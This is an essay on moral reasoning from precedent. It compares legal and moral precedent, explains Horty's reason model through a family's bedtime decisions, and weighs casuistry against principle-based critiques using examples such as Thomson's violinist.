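# Whether Past Precedent Can Guide Moral Judgement in Unprecedented Situations

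## What a moral precedent is and what makes a case unprecedented

People who are unsure whether an act is right or wrong often compare it with one they are sure about. Judges do this under fairly strict rules and call the earlier decisions precedents. Parents, doctors, friends and philosophers do it under looser rules, usually without naming it. The practice works well enough for closely similar acts. Whether it still works for an act nobody has judged before, or in a world that has changed since the old judgement, depends a good deal on what a precedent is and how much help one expects from it.

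### Drunk driving and texting

In *Drinking, Texting, and Moral Arguments from Analogy* (2015), Jason Swartwood presents a complete argument of this sort as a dialogue between a father and his daughter. The daughter thinks drunk driving is clearly wrong because it puts people at unnecessary risk, but she sees nothing very bad in a little texting at the wheel. Her father has read research suggesting that texting slows a driver's reactions as much as drinking does, possibly more. So he writes down two premises, that driving drunk is wrong and that texting while driving is relevantly similar to driving drunk, and concludes that texting while driving is wrong.

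He calls two cases "relevantly similar" if they are alike in every respect that matters morally, however much they differ in other ways. For example, nobody thinks it matters which hand a thief uses to take a candy bar. To escape the conclusion, the daughter has to find a difference that exists and matters morally.

She first points out that a texting driver is sober. Her father tests whether this difference matters by changing the settled case to remove it. He imagines a drink that does not intoxicate but makes a driver so distractible that he responds to danger as badly as a drunk. The daughter judges this driver as harshly as the drunk one, so sobriety as such cannot excuse the texter. She then objects that a texter, who can put the phone down, is impaired only now and then. Her father imagines a drunkenness that the driver can switch on and off, and this does not seem to excuse anybody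 either. She herself drops the objection that texting is legal in some places, since legal acts can be wrong. She also claims that people need to text. Her father concedes that real necessity would matter, but says it is hardly ever present, because a driver can text before setting out, text on arrival or pull over. Texting while driving is therefore still wrong, and for the same reason as drunk driving.

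That verdict is only as reliable as the evidence about reaction times. Near the end, the daughter offers a rival comparison and asks why texting isn't permissible when talking to a passenger is. Her father suspects that a passenger impairs the driver less, since the driver's eyes can stay on the road and the passenger can warn of danger, but he admits that nobody can establish this by reflection alone.

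### The terms

A moral precedent is an earlier case, together with the judgement made on it, that someone uses as a reason for judging a later case. Drunk driving serves as one in this argument. It is also a paradigm case, meaning one whose moral verdict nearly everyone accepts and from which people start when reasoning about harder cases. Many moral precedents are not paradigm cases. A family's decision about who looked after grandfather last winter can be a precedent for this winter even if no outsider has heard of it.

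A factor is a feature of a case that counts for or against a verdict. The driver's slowed reactions and the lack of any need to text are factors, but the colour of the car is not. Distinguishing means declining to follow a precedent by pointing to a relevant difference in the new case, as the daughter keeps trying to do. A principle is a general statement about what one ought to do, such as that one should not put others at unnecessary risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* (2003) uses the word loosely, to include statements that allow exceptions, such as "one should normally help those in dire need". This loose use suits argument from cases, where few people claim to have a principle with no exceptions.

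Casuistry is moral reasoning that moves by analogy from paradigm cases to doubtful ones. According to the same entry, the Catholic casuists of the Renaissance and the Talmudic casuists could rely on broad agreement about their paradigm cases. Where people share fewer paradigm cases, casuistry becomes more tentative, though almost everywhere it still has some settled cases.

Lawyers distinguish precedent from analogy. According to Grant Lamond's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a court follows a precedent because the two cases are the same, and an analogy because they are similar. No two cases are identical, so "the same" has to mean the same in all relevant respects. A court must follow a precedent or distinguish it, unless it has the power to overrule it. An analogy only gives the court a reason to decide one way, and the reason is stronger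 when the analogy is closer. If the law lets people consent to a tattoo, that is a strong reason to let them consent to a decorative branding, but the lawfulness of boxing is a much weaker reason to permit injuries in sadomasochistic sex. Whether two things are analogous also depends on the question at issue. Knives are analogous to guns if the question concerns weapons, and to teaspoons if it concerns cutlery.

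On Lamond's division, Swartwood's argument is not quite an argument from analogy, despite its title, because it claims that texting and drunk driving are the same in every morally relevant respect. The mismatch arises because a moral judgement usually lacks anything like a court's written ruling, which goes some way towards marking out which later cases count as the same. People therefore move from calling cases similar to calling them the same in every relevant respect, with nothing to signal the change. A claim of sameness decides the new case, while a claim of similarity only supports deciding it the same way. The term "moral precedent" covers both. *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike*, a law journal article, points out that any two things are alike in some respects and unlike in others. Much therefore depends on which respects are relevant, and that is a separate dispute.

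### How moral precedent differs from legal precedent

In 2020 the US Supreme Court struck down a Louisiana law that required doctors who performed abortions to hold admitting privileges at a nearby hospital. *Precedent and Fairness* (Perry, 2023) recounts that most of the justices thought the Court had been wrong to strike down a nearly identical Texas law four years earlier, but the Court followed that decision anyway. Courts do this throughout the common-law world, in legal systems such as the English and the American, where past decisions are a source of law.

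Lamond explains the practice by distinguishing two kinds of authority. A decision has theoretical authority when the circumstances in which it was made (who decided, on what evidence, with how much time) are good grounds for believing it correct. It has practical authority when it helps to make the law, so that what the court declared is law because the court declared it. Legal precedents have practical authority. A moral judgement seems to have theoretical authority at most. Judging that it is permissible to deceive a friend does not make it permissible, and a wrong judgement seems to bind nobody, so a person who comes to think she judged wrongly last year is free to reopen the matter.

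The contrast shrinks, however, when the case is new. Courts repeat some of their mistakes when the facts are the same, but they have no duty to extend a mistake to different facts. The common law long held that a husband could not commit rape against his wife. By the twentieth century lawyers increasingly saw the rule as archaic and objectionable, and Lamond reports that no one suggested extending it to unmarried couples who lived together. A judge deciding whether to extend an old decision therefore asks whether its rationale was good, much as anyone else would.

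There remain three reasons for giving weight to past moral judgements, and they do not hold up equally well when the case is new.

One reason to consult past judgements is that they are evidence. A verdict that someone reached calmly, with the facts in view and nothing to gain, is more likely to be right than one improvised under pressure. Lamond remarks that people are also often surer of their judgements about particular cases than of any theory that would explain them, which gives them a reason to start from cases. But evidence about one case applies to another only to the extent that the facts that supported the first verdict recur in the second, and with a new kind of act, it is uncertain whether they do.

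Many people also think that fairness requires treating like cases alike. Lyons (1985), in *Formal Justice and Judicial Precedent*, argued against the most ambitious use of this maxim, the claim that it gives courts some reason to follow every past decision, however regrettable. In Perry's example, a court has executed an innocent defendant, and fairness gives it no reason at all to execute the next innocent defendant. Perry accepts only a weaker principle, that if one has treated a case correctly, it is fair to treat a like case the same way and unfair to treat it differently. Suppose two people commit the same offence, and the one correct sentence is four months. If the first gets four months and the second gets three, the first has a grievance.

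If the old verdict was correct and the new case really is alike, the same verdict is correct for the new case even without the weaker principle. The principle makes the clearest difference when more than one answer was acceptable to begin with. Lamond makes this point about courts, and it also holds for a teacher who could reasonably have given a bereaved student either two or three extra days. Once she has given three, she has a new reason to give three to the next bereaved student. Perry strengthens the principle by adding that a court is generally as likely to have been right about an earlier case as it is to be right about a like case now, so the court loses no accuracy by following the earlier decision and may gain fairness. This is a good argument when nobody can find a relevant difference between the two cases, but it does not cover a case with a new feature that might matter.

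The remaining reason is reliance. If a mother has always let her children take turns in the front seat, the child whose turn it is has a complaint when she drops the rule as they are getting into the car. But past conduct does not by itself create such a claim. In Lamond's example, a stationery supplier who received an order from a company at the start of the year may hope for another, but has no right to expect it. Where an act did not exist until recently, people cannot have relied on an earlier verdict about it. At most, they may have relied on a more general practice that they expected to cover the new act.

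### Four kinds of novelty

Cases can be new in different ways. The four categories below are this report's own, and a case may fit more than one.

The mildest kind of novelty is a new instance of a familiar act. For example, a man takes his flatmate's headphones and sells them. Nobody has judged this particular theft, and the headphones may be a model that came out last week, but neither fact bears on the verdict. The case is not strictly unprecedented, because an unprecedented case differs from all judged cases in at least one way that may bear on the verdict.

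A case may also contain a new factor. Towards the end of Swartwood's dialogue, the daughter asks about texting in a car that drives itself or warns of collisions. None of the drivers in the settled cases had such a car. It counts in the texter's favour, but nobody yet knows how much. Her father answers that they would have to reconsider the analogy. If the evidence showed a similar level of unnecessary risk, she would again have to find a relevant difference.

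Sometimes the factors people have always weighed stay the same while the world around the act changes. A woman waters her garden every summer evening, as her parents did, in a town whose reservoir was always full. After several dry years, the reservoir is nearly empty. Her hose, garden and motives are the same, but the old verdict that her watering is nobody else's business may no longer be right. That verdict depended on a background condition, a fact about the world that people assumed without stating it. Once a neighbour mentions the reservoir, the shortage becomes another factor to weigh, so the border between a changed background and a new factor is not sharp. The distinction is still useful because people notice a new device, but they can keep applying an old verdict without noticing that a background condition no longer holds.

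Finally, the moral concept itself does not settle some cases. A married man has carried on a romance for two years in an online game with a player whose name and face he does not know. His wife calls it infidelity, and he calls it part of the game. They may agree on all the facts, and agree that infidelity is wrong, and still be stuck, because they learned the word from affairs in which the unfaithful partner could at least identify the other person. More facts about the game would not help them much, and they have to decide what they minded about infidelity. Philosophers use the term "open texture" for the possibility that any concept will meet a case that its past use does not settle.

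### What "guide" can mean

The claim that precedent can guide judgement in cases like these can be strong or weak. In its strongest form, it means that a precedent settles the verdict. For example, if drunk driving is wrong and texting at the wheel is the same in every way that matters, then texting at the wheel is wrong too. Swartwood's argument settles the verdict in this way if both of its premises are true.

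On a more modest reading, a precedent limits which verdicts a person may combine. Lamond lists three main replies to a moral analogy: that the same rationale covers both cases, that the cases differ in a relevant way, or that the original judgement was mistaken. So the daughter may not condemn drunk driving and excuse texting unless she finds a relevant difference between them. If she finds none, she should revise one of the two verdicts, but the precedent does not determine which. This limit is fairly soft. Lamond observes that people sometimes keep two judgements that seem inconsistent, believing both correct without knowing how to reconcile them. That can be reasonable for a while, if they treat the apparent inconsistency as a reason to keep looking for the difference.

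On the least demanding reading, a precedent shows people what to consider in a new case. Lamond describes analogies in ordinary moral deliberation as useful heuristic devices, and they can be useful in this way even when they decide nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral reasoning gives the example of surrogacy contracts, under which a woman bears a child for other people. According to the entry, the scientific and technological novelties involved make moral perception a shaky guide here. One may liken the contract to an agreement with a babysitter, which is clearly acceptable, or to an agreement with a prostitute, which is not clearly so. The two comparisons support different conclusions, so together they cannot settle the matter. But one draws attention to payment for the care of a child and the other to payment for the intimate use of a body, and a person who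 has considered both knows better what she has to decide. Showing that old verdicts do not decide new cases is therefore not an objection to using them in this way.

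## How far an earlier decision binds a later one

People who make a rule have certain cases in mind, and sooner or later a case arises that they did not foresee. Aristotle discusses this in Book V of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, under the name of equity. He observes that laws have to be universal, but on some matters no universal statement is correct, so the lawgiver settles for what is right in the usual case. When the law gives the wrong result in an unusual case, a judge should correct the law by deciding as the lawgiver would have decided had he been there. Aristotle compares such a decision to the soft lead ruler from Lesbos, which bent to fit the stone it measured.

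If a later judge may reshape an earlier rule whenever he thinks it gives the wrong result, it is hard to see how the rule ever bound him. The legal historian A. W. B. Simpson found the same difficulty in the common law and called it a paradox, because judges are supposed to follow the rules of earlier cases for the sake of consistency, yet the rules change from case to case.

The philosopher John Horty (2025) illustrates the difficulty with a household example. Jack and Jo have two children, Emma, who has just turned nine, and Max, who is twelve, and they have agreed to respect each other's decisions about them. One night Emma asks Jo whether she can stay up and watch television. She has done her chores and homework but has not finished her dinner. Jo says yes because Emma is now nine. The next night Max asks Jack the same thing. He has also done his chores and left some of his dinner, but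 he has not done his homework, and Jack refuses for that reason. Max can complain that the household now has a rule that children aged nine or over can stay up, and that it applies to him.

### Two limits on changing a rule

On what is probably the most common view among legal theorists, Jack may distinguish the two cases by pointing to the homework, and amend Jo's rule to say that children of nine or over can stay up unless they have failed to complete their homework. Joseph Raz, who drew on Simpson's work, set two conditions on such amendments. The later decision-maker may only narrow the rule by adding restrictions, and the narrowed rule must still support the verdict in the case that introduced the original rule and in any other case since decided by that rule.

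Jack's amendment meets both conditions. If he had instead replaced Jo's rule with one that lets girls stay up, Emma could still have watched television and Max could not, but the new rule would not be a narrower version of the old one, because it would also let a seven-year-old girl stay up. If he had added that the child must have finished dinner, he would have narrowed the rule and excluded Max, but he would have excluded Emma too.

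Under these conditions Jo's decision limits what Jack can do. It is less clear why Jack should accept the conditions if he thinks he can improve the rule in a way they don't allow. He may sincerely believe that eating dinner matters more than being nine, and then a rule that took account of this would seem better to him. Horty answers by giving up the assumption that Jack is bound by a rule.

### Ranking the reasons

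Under Horty's "reason model", which he developed from a proposal by Lamond, Jack must respect how Jo weighed the reasons before her. Emma's age was a reason to let her stay up, her unfinished dinner was a reason not to, and Jo ranked the first reason above the second. Jack may make any decision consistent with that ranking.

The first step in applying the model is to list the factors and sort them by the verdict they favour. How people arrive at the list is a separate, difficult question. Emma's age (A) and finished chores (C) favour staying up, while her unfinished dinner (D) favours bed, so the facts of her case are the set {A, C, D}.

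A decision rests on some or all of the winning side's factors. Jo mentioned only Emma's age, so her reason is {A}. In deciding, she ranked this reason above every reason the losing side could have drawn from the same facts. The only such reason was the unfinished dinner, so the ranking is {D} < {A}. This means {A, C} also outranks {D}, because adding support to a reason does not weaken it. But her decision does not establish whether finished chores alone would outrank an unfinished dinner, because she did not rely on the chores.

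Finally, a new decision must not make the ranking inconsistent by putting one reason above another that already ranks above it. Mullins (2026) gives these definitions in symbols in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*. In the slightly simplified version below, s is a verdict, t is the opposite verdict, and X(s) is the set of factors in X that favour s.

| Notion | In symbols | In words |
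|---|---|---|
| Decided case | c = ⟨X, R, s⟩, with R ⊆ X(s) | The factors present, the reason for the decision, and the verdict |
| Ranking from one case | U < V if U ⊆ X(t) and R ⊆ V, where V favours s | The reason given, and any reason that includes it, outranks every reason available to the losing side |
| Ranking from a set of cases Γ | U < V if some case in Γ yields U < V | Each past decision contributes its own rankings |
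| Inconsistency | U < V and V < U, for some U and V | Two reasons each outrank the other |
| Permissible decision | Γ is consistent and remains so when ⟨X, R, s⟩ joins it | The new decision contradicts no earlier ranking |
| Required verdict | s is required in X if no reason in X(t) permits t | Every way of deciding for the other side would contradict an earlier ranking |

When Max asks, the facts are {A, C, D, H}, where H is the unfinished homework. Jack refuses because of H, so he ranks {H} above {A, C}, and therefore above {A}. This is consistent with Jo's ranking of age above dinner, and homework now ranks above both. If Jack had refused because Max left his dinner, he would have ranked {D} above {A}, contradicting Jo. So he may send Max to bed because of the homework, but not because of the dinner alone.

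Horty proves that the decisions Jack can reach by narrowing Jo's rule within Raz's conditions are exactly those that keep the ranking consistent. This gives the conditions a justification they had lacked. It also separates distinguishing from overruling, since Jack distinguishes Jo's decision if he leaves her ranking intact and overrules it if he reverses part of it.

### Three more evenings

Later that week Emma asks Jack whether she can stay up. The facts are the same as on the first night, except that she has spent the afternoon helping an elderly neighbour. Nobody in the family has judged a case with this feature, but Jack still has to say yes. His only possible reason for refusing is the dinner, which Jo has already ranked below Emma's age, and helping the neighbour is just another reason to let her stay up. An old decision can therefore settle an unprecedented case.

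Jack might also have to say yes if Emma had not done her chores, depending on how undone chores count. If they are just the absence of a reason for staying up, he must say yes, because Jo's reason did not include chores. If they are a reason for going to bed, he has a new objection that Jo never considered, and he may refuse. Prakken examines this difference between an absent factor and a negated one in *A Formal Analysis of some Factor- and Precedent-based Accounts of Precedential Constraint*.

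On another evening Emma has done her chores and left some dinner as before, but she has to get up at five for a school trip. The early start (E) is a new factor on the side that lost in Jo's decision. Jack may refuse because of it, ranking {A, C} below {E}, or he may let her stay up because she is nine, ranking {D, E} below {A}. Neither decision contradicts the earlier ranking. Jo's decision does not help him choose, because she never weighed an early start against anything.

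Whichever he chooses, he and Jo will have less freedom afterwards. If he refuses, a nine-year-old with a five o'clock start will have to go to bed next time too, unless she has something in her favour that Emma lacked. If he gives in, an early start and an unfinished dinner together will no longer be enough to send a nine-year-old to bed.

Mullins gives an example in which a court has ruled that an airline did not discriminate when it refused to carry a passenger's pet crocodile. The crocodile was on a leash or in a cage, but the court ruled for the airline because the animal posed a safety or hygiene risk. The next passenger brings a dog that is also restrained and also poses such a risk, but it is an assistance animal. The court may not decide for this passenger on the ground that the dog is restrained, because the same risk outweighed that reason in the crocodile's case. It may decide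 for him on the ground that he needs the dog's assistance, or it may follow the first decision and find for the airline.

In the model, even a very weak new reason can be enough to permit a different decision. Suppose the only new point against Emma is that Max would like the sofa to himself. If the family counts this as a reason at all, Jack can send her to bed because of it without inconsistency, although most people would call that a bad decision. Consistency with past decisions is therefore a fairly low standard, and Horty does not suggest that it is the only one. He describes a person who gives reasons whatever importance they seem to deserve, except where earlier decisions have already ranked them.

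On the third evening, Emma has not touched her plate, whereas she had left only two sprouts when Jo let her stay up. "Has not finished her dinner" is true on both nights, so the facts are again {A, C, D} and Jack has to say yes. He may reasonably feel that the dinner counts for more this time, but the model cannot represent this, because each factor is either present or absent.

Horty's later work on magnitudes helps with this problem by describing situations in terms of characteristics that can be present to a greater or lesser degree. Jo's decision about two sprouts therefore need not settle what to do about a full plate. Horty's original definitions, which seemed to carry over naturally, led to a difficulty that required him to refine the ranking itself, and he returned to the subject in *Modifying the reason model*. Prakken criticises Horty's treatment of degrees and a similar one by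 Adam Rigoni, and proposes an alternative that is less expressive but arguably easier to use.

Degrees do not help when the amount stays the same but its importance changes. Suppose Emma again leaves two sprouts, but a doctor has since said that she is badly underweight. Her parents can add the finding to the list as a new factor, and then Jack is free to refuse. But until one of them sees that it belongs there, the model returns the old verdict. The same can happen on a larger scale when the circumstances behind an old judgement change.

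### Where precedent leaves the verdict open

These evenings illustrate a general result of the model. A precedent does not apply if the reason behind it is missing from the new case, as when an eight-year-old asks to stay up. If the reason is present, the precedent requires the same verdict unless the new case has an opposing factor that the old one lacked. Even one such factor leaves the verdict open. Many troubling cases have one, since people often hesitate over a new act because of a consideration that nobody had to weigh before.

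Where there are several precedents, a new opposing reason can consist entirely of factors from earlier cases. Suppose age had outweighed unfinished dinner on one night and unfinished homework on another, and no child had yet left both unfinished. Jack could refuse a child who had finished neither without contradicting either decision, because nobody had ranked the two failings together against age. This seems right, since two weak objections can add up to a strong one.

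Each decision on an open case, however, adds to the ranking and so constrains the next. *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*, an earlier article by the same philosopher, describes how courts build a shared ranking of reasons case by case, without any court having to foresee the whole. A family or a profession could do the same with its moral judgements if its members were willing to treat one another's decisions as binding, as Jack and Jo have agreed to do. Without such an agreement, Jack could simply tell Jo that she ranked the reasons wrongly.

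### When the reason is unclear

All this assumes that everyone knows the reason for the earlier decision. Mullins points out that courts sometimes avoid a precedent by reinterpreting it. They treat a fact that the earlier court did not rely on as necessary to the outcome. Jack might do this by insisting that Jo let Emma stay up because she was nine *and* had done her chores. Jo's reason would then be {A, C} instead of {A}, and it would not apply to a nine-year-old who had not done her chores.

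If later judges could always reinterpret an earlier court's reason, they could read into it every fact that favoured the winning side. The court's stated reason would no longer matter, and a precedent would bind only where the new case had all of those facts and no new ones favouring the other side. Mullins shows that the reason model would then become equivalent to this weaker view, which he calls the result model. He does not think that this defeats the reason model. He treats such reinterpretation as a limited form of overruling, which needs a different justification from distinguishing, and he explores further limits on when courts may do it.

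Moral precedents are more prone to the same difficulty, because people seldom state their reasons as neatly as Jo did. Suppose a woman once lied to her dying aunt about a cousin's arrest and still thinks she was right. She may not know whether she was right because her aunt was dying, because the truth would have hurt her aunt badly, or because her aunt could have done nothing about the arrest. If not, she can rely on the old verdict with some confidence only when all three features recur and there is no new objection. She is then left with something close to the result model, and has less help in new cases than a court that can read an earlier court's reasons.

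### The case for fixed rules

In *Judges as Rulemakers*, Alexander and Sherwin (2004) defend a stricter view of precedent. They argue that if judges reasoned flawlessly, earlier decisions should have only the weight they naturally carry in moral reasoning. But judges make mistakes, and they will make fewer if they treat the rules laid down in earlier decisions as authoritative. Alexander and Sherwin reject compromises in which judges reason from the results of past cases or from principles implicit in them. On their view, only the rule is binding, so Max has a good complaint. Jo's rule covers him, and Jack must either let Max stay up or, if Jack has the authority, overrule the rule openly.

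People do something similar outside the courts. A man who has resolved never to drive after drinking may decide, after two glasses of wine, that tonight is different because the roads are empty and his house is close. He is distinguishing tonight from the cases he thinks his resolution covers, but the wine has impaired his judgement. A fixed rule protects him from this reasoning better than a ranking of reasons, which he can escape by thinking of a new consideration.

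Fixed rules also make decisions easier to predict. Stevens (2020), in *Setting Precedents Without Making Norms?*, reports Jeremy Waldron's argument that courts always have a duty to formulate a general norm, so that people do not depend on the unpredictable will of whoever judges them. The paper's example is *Dillon v. Legg*, a 1968 California case in which a child had died in a car accident while her mother and sister looked on. Under the existing rule, the sister could claim for emotional distress because she had been close enough for the car to hit her, but the mother, who had been slightly farther away, could not. The court thought this showed that the rule was arbitrary. It allowed the mother's claim but refused to replace the rule with another fixed one. Instead, it told later courts to consider how near the claimant was, whether she witnessed the accident directly and how closely she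 was related to the victim.

Judge Burke, who dissented, asked how near and how closely related a claimant had to be. He complained that trial courts would now have to draw artificial and unpredictable distinctions. Stevens takes this worry seriously but argues that respect for the rule of law can sometimes favour an open-ended decision like this one. At least one later court treated the considerations as factors to weigh rather than conditions every claimant had to meet.

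Against the fixed-rule view, Horty argues that a decision can constrain people even if its rule can be changed. Jack may amend Jo's rule, but he still cannot send Max to bed for leaving his dinner. Horty also argues that the practice is a rational way, though perhaps not the only one, for people with different values to arrive at a common ranking of reasons. Jo settles one part of the ranking and Jack another, and they do not have to agree in advance on rules for everything.

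This answers the charge that nothing really binds, but it does not show that people who rank reasons make fewer mistakes than people who apply rules. Alexander and Sherwin may well be right that people who apply rules make fewer mistakes in familiar cases. Their argument is weaker when the case is new in a way that matters. Jo was not thinking about five o'clock starts when she said nine-year-olds could stay up, so her rule reflects no knowledge about early starts that Jack lacks. He might still follow it because he is tired and cross and does not trust himself, or because Emma was counting on it. Those can be good reasons, but they do not make the rule more likely to be right about early starts.

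### A robot childminder

Researchers have mostly tried to give machines norms in one of two ways, according to Thoelke (2024) in *Towards a generalized Reason model*. They either write the norms by hand in a logical language or have the machine learn them from training data. Both approaches lack some desirable properties, such as transparency or scalability. Canavotto (2023), in *Piecemeal knowledge acquisition for computational normative reasoning*, presents a hybrid approach, developed with Horty and modelled on the common law, in which the machine's norms grow out of decisions about particular cases. One possible application is a robot childminder.

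Such a robot could work out from Jo's decision about Emma and Jack's about Max that it must not send a nine-year-old to bed merely for leaving her dinner. But on the first evening before an early school trip, either answer would be consistent with everything its owners had decided so far. The robot would have to choose some other way or ask Jack or Jo, whose answer would then become a precedent for the next early start.

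## What makes two cases alike in the way that matters

Jack and Jo could rank their reasons because they agreed on what the reasons were. Both thought it mattered that Emma had turned nine, but not that she asked on a Tuesday. In an unfamiliar case, people often disagree about what counts as a reason, and then they cannot tell which old case the new one resembles. Some philosophers think careful comparison with settled cases is enough to find out. Others think a useful comparison first requires a principle that picks out the features to compare.

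### Working outwards from a clear case

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin worked with the first US national commission on research ethics. He noticed that its members could often agree on contentious questions, such as research on prisoners and children, although they would never have agreed on their deepest reasons. He and the ethicist Albert Jonsen later revived casuistry, which had long had a bad reputation.

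John Arras describes the casuists' method in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Bioethics* (2010). The casuist begins with the particulars of the case, such as who did what, how much and for how long, and compares them with one or more paradigm cases. Famous paradigms in medicine include the case of Karen Quinlan, whose parents went to court for permission to take her off a ventilator, and the Tuskegee study, in which US government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated to observe the disease. The less a new case resembles the paradigm in its decisive features, the less confident the casuist is in the verdict.

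Suppose a nurse sells a patient's records to a newspaper. Nearly everyone would condemn this, so it can serve as a paradigm. A second nurse tells her husband over dinner which of their neighbours is on her ward. She isn't paid and the news goes no further, but she has still shared something private, and most people would call it wrong, though less confidently. At a party, a third describes a patient's odd illness without naming anybody. A fourth tells a patient's frightened sister how the operation went, before the patient is awake to say whether he minds. The verdict on the first nurse gives little support to a verdict on the fourth, and a casuist might do better to start from a different paradigm, such as a nurse who comforts a worried relative.

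Jonsen (1991), in *Casuistry as methodology in clinical ethics*, calls this arranging of cases "taxonomy" and uses "kinetics" for the way one case shifts people's judgement of others. On his account, unprecedented circumstances can turn a marginal case into a paradigm. A patient who could breathe only with a machine was an oddity when ventilators were new, but Quinlan's case later became the one with which people compared others. So a casuist does not need an old paradigm for every new case, but somebody has to judge the first case of a kind without one.

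### Agreeing on cases but not on reasons

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein turned Toulmin's observation about the commission into a general defence of analogy. Alexander's 1996 article *Bad Beginnings* summarises this defence in order to attack it. In one example, English courts had let a finder keep banknotes from the floor of a shop, but had awarded the landowner two gold rings from the bottom of a pool. Then somebody found a brooch in a window frame of a requisitioned house whose owner had never lived there. People with rival political philosophies can agree that the brooch is more like the banknotes than the rings. They need only a modest reason, perhaps that the owner had never really taken charge of the house. Sunstein calls such agreements "incompletely theorised" and values them because they let people with very different moral outlooks settle a dispute.

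This helps a committee that has to decide quickly, but people who agree on the settled cases for different reasons may disagree about a new one. Suppose Ruth and Tom both condemn the nurse who sold the records, and agree about the other nurses too. Ruth thinks that patients will stay away from hospitals they cannot trust, while Tom thinks that facts about a person's body are that person's to share or keep. Then a patient tests positive for an inherited disease and forbids his doctor to tell anyone, though his sister may carry the same gene and could benefit from early treatment. Ruth asks whether people would avoid the test if doctors warned relatives, while Tom asks whether the result is the patient's alone to keep private, since it also reveals something about his sister. Neither question came up in the earlier cases, and the answers may well lead them to different verdicts.

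### The argument that principles do the work

Alexander's objection to analogy goes deeper. Put in general terms, and applied to morality as well as law, it runs roughly as follows.

1. Any two cases are alike in countless ways and unlike in countless others.
2. A likeness therefore supports a verdict only if it concerns a feature that matters.
3. Only a principle can pick out the features that matter.
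4. Anyone who has the principle can apply it directly to the new case.
5. So the precedent does no work.

One of Sunstein's examples illustrates the first two steps. A rule bars dogs from restaurants but makes an exception for guide dogs, and an airport policeman walks in with a drug-sniffing dog. The dog is like a guide dog because it is working, but it is also like a pet because the policeman could eat there without it, and examining the dog more closely would not settle which likeness matters.

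Alexander makes the point with a zoologist who has taken over a colleague's unfinished list. The colleague classed flounders, mackerel, whale sharks, whales and porpoises as fish, and elephants, bats, kangaroos and pigs as mammals. The new zoologist must classify a seal while treating the existing entries as authoritative. He can find similarities between a seal and a porpoise, and between a seal and a bat, but he has no good reason to give either set more weight. He needs the correct principles of classification, but he cannot apply them consistently while porpoises count as fish. Alexander adds that the zoologist's answers will probably depend on the order in which the animals arrive.

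This is a serious problem for judges who must accept their predecessors' mistakes. A moral reasoner is in a better position, because she can move the porpoise to the other list. Alexander himself allows that cases have a role in moral reasoning, which he thinks may proceed by "reflective equilibrium", where a person revises her principles or her judgements about cases until they fit together. She treats other people's verdicts as evidence, and she can add or remove details from an imagined case to see what difference they make, whereas a court has only the facts that the earlier judge thought worth recording.

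Cases can therefore help with moral judgement, because people use them to test their principles. The fourth step leaves this out by taking the principle as given. Scott Brewer, another legal scholar whom Alexander criticises, describes how people arrive at a principle. When they are unsure about a case, they guess at a rule that would sort the cases they are sure of. They then ask whether there is a good reason for the rule, revise the rule or the reason if necessary, and apply the result. Someone might guess that restaurants should admit working dogs, and then ask why guide dogs are exempt. If the reason is that a blind diner cannot manage without one, then it doesn't matter whether a dog is a working dog, and the policeman needs some other argument. Brewer thinks that guessing the rule takes imagination and that no procedure can fully capture it.

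The third step is also too strong. Arras accepts that analogical reasoning is "not self-directed", but he says that a sense of what is ethically relevant and a general moral outlook can direct it, as well as principles. People often have such a sense before they can state a principle that would explain it. For example, they know that it does not matter which hand a thief used, though few could give a complete account of theft. If "principle" covers any sense of relevance, the third step becomes more plausible, but casuists have little reason to resist it. Jonsen describes a paradigm as a case to which some principle applies especially clearly. Toulmin was more radical and held that principles only remind people of what was important in past decisions.

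Another defence of casuistry, *Critiques of casuistry and why they are mistaken*, recommends comparing a case with two or more paradigms. This helps with the case of the patient and his sister, where we can compare the doctor with both the nurse who sold the records and a man who sees that a bridge has collapsed but doesn't warn the next driver. If the doctor speaks, he resembles the nurse; if he keeps quiet, he resembles the man at the bridge. The comparisons show what is at stake on each side, but not which side should prevail.

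Critics of casuistry, including Arras, have also complained that it depends on convention. A casuist in a slaveholding town would probably have counted returning a runaway slave as a paradigm of honesty about property, and could have reasoned carefully from it. Casuists can answer that they are free to reject a paradigm, much as a court may overrule a precedent. But they then need a reason, which has to come from a principle or from other cases that they judge differently.

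### What a comparison can uncover

In 1971 the philosopher Judith Thomson asked her readers to imagine waking up attached to an unconscious violinist, who will die unless he can use their kidneys for nine months. Most people think it would be outrageous if they had to stay attached. Thomson used the example to challenge the view that a fetus's right to life is enough to make abortion wrong.

Smith (2002), in *Analogy in moral deliberation*, thinks it is worth comparing pregnancy to being attached to the violinist even if the analogy fails. A critic may object that a pregnant woman has usually done something voluntary to bring about her situation, whereas music lovers kidnapped the person attached to the violinist. The critic has then named a feature of pregnancy that he thinks matters, perhaps for the first time. In Smith's view, it takes imagination to construct an analogy, and theory and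 logic to judge it.

Jonathan Dancy, probably the best-known critic of moral principles, doubts that people can learn much from imaginary cases. He argues that they cannot know whether the violinist case is a reliable guide to abortion until they have worked out what matters morally in abortion, and by then they no longer need the violinist case. This resembles the argument that principles make precedents unnecessary, except that knowledge of the new case replaces the principle.

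Smith replies that a comparison can draw attention to features that were already there. This seems right, up to a point. Someone who had thought only about the fetus's right to life may notice, after reading Thomson, that a right to live might not include a right to use another person's body. She can then consider this in the case of pregnancy itself, even though nobody has ever been attached to a violinist. The comparison gives her a question about pregnancy that she still has to answer.

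### Whether wrong acts have anything in common

Dancy's wider view, called moral particularism, is harder to reconcile with the use of precedents. Most philosophers who believe in principles accept that a reason can be weighty in one case and slight in another. Dancy holds that it can also count for an act in one case and against it in another. If a family is hiding Jews and lies to the Nazis at the door, a conventional defender of principles will say that the lie counts against what they did but that other considerations vastly outweigh it. Dancy would say that nothing counts against it at all. Arras remarks that the two views lead to the same verdict here and doubts that the difference matters much in practice.

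If the same reason can count against one act and in favour of another, someone who knows that lying has counted against every act she has judged still cannot be sure that it will count against the next one. Dancy therefore thinks we should first ask "What is the nature of the case before us?" rather than which other cases it most resembles.

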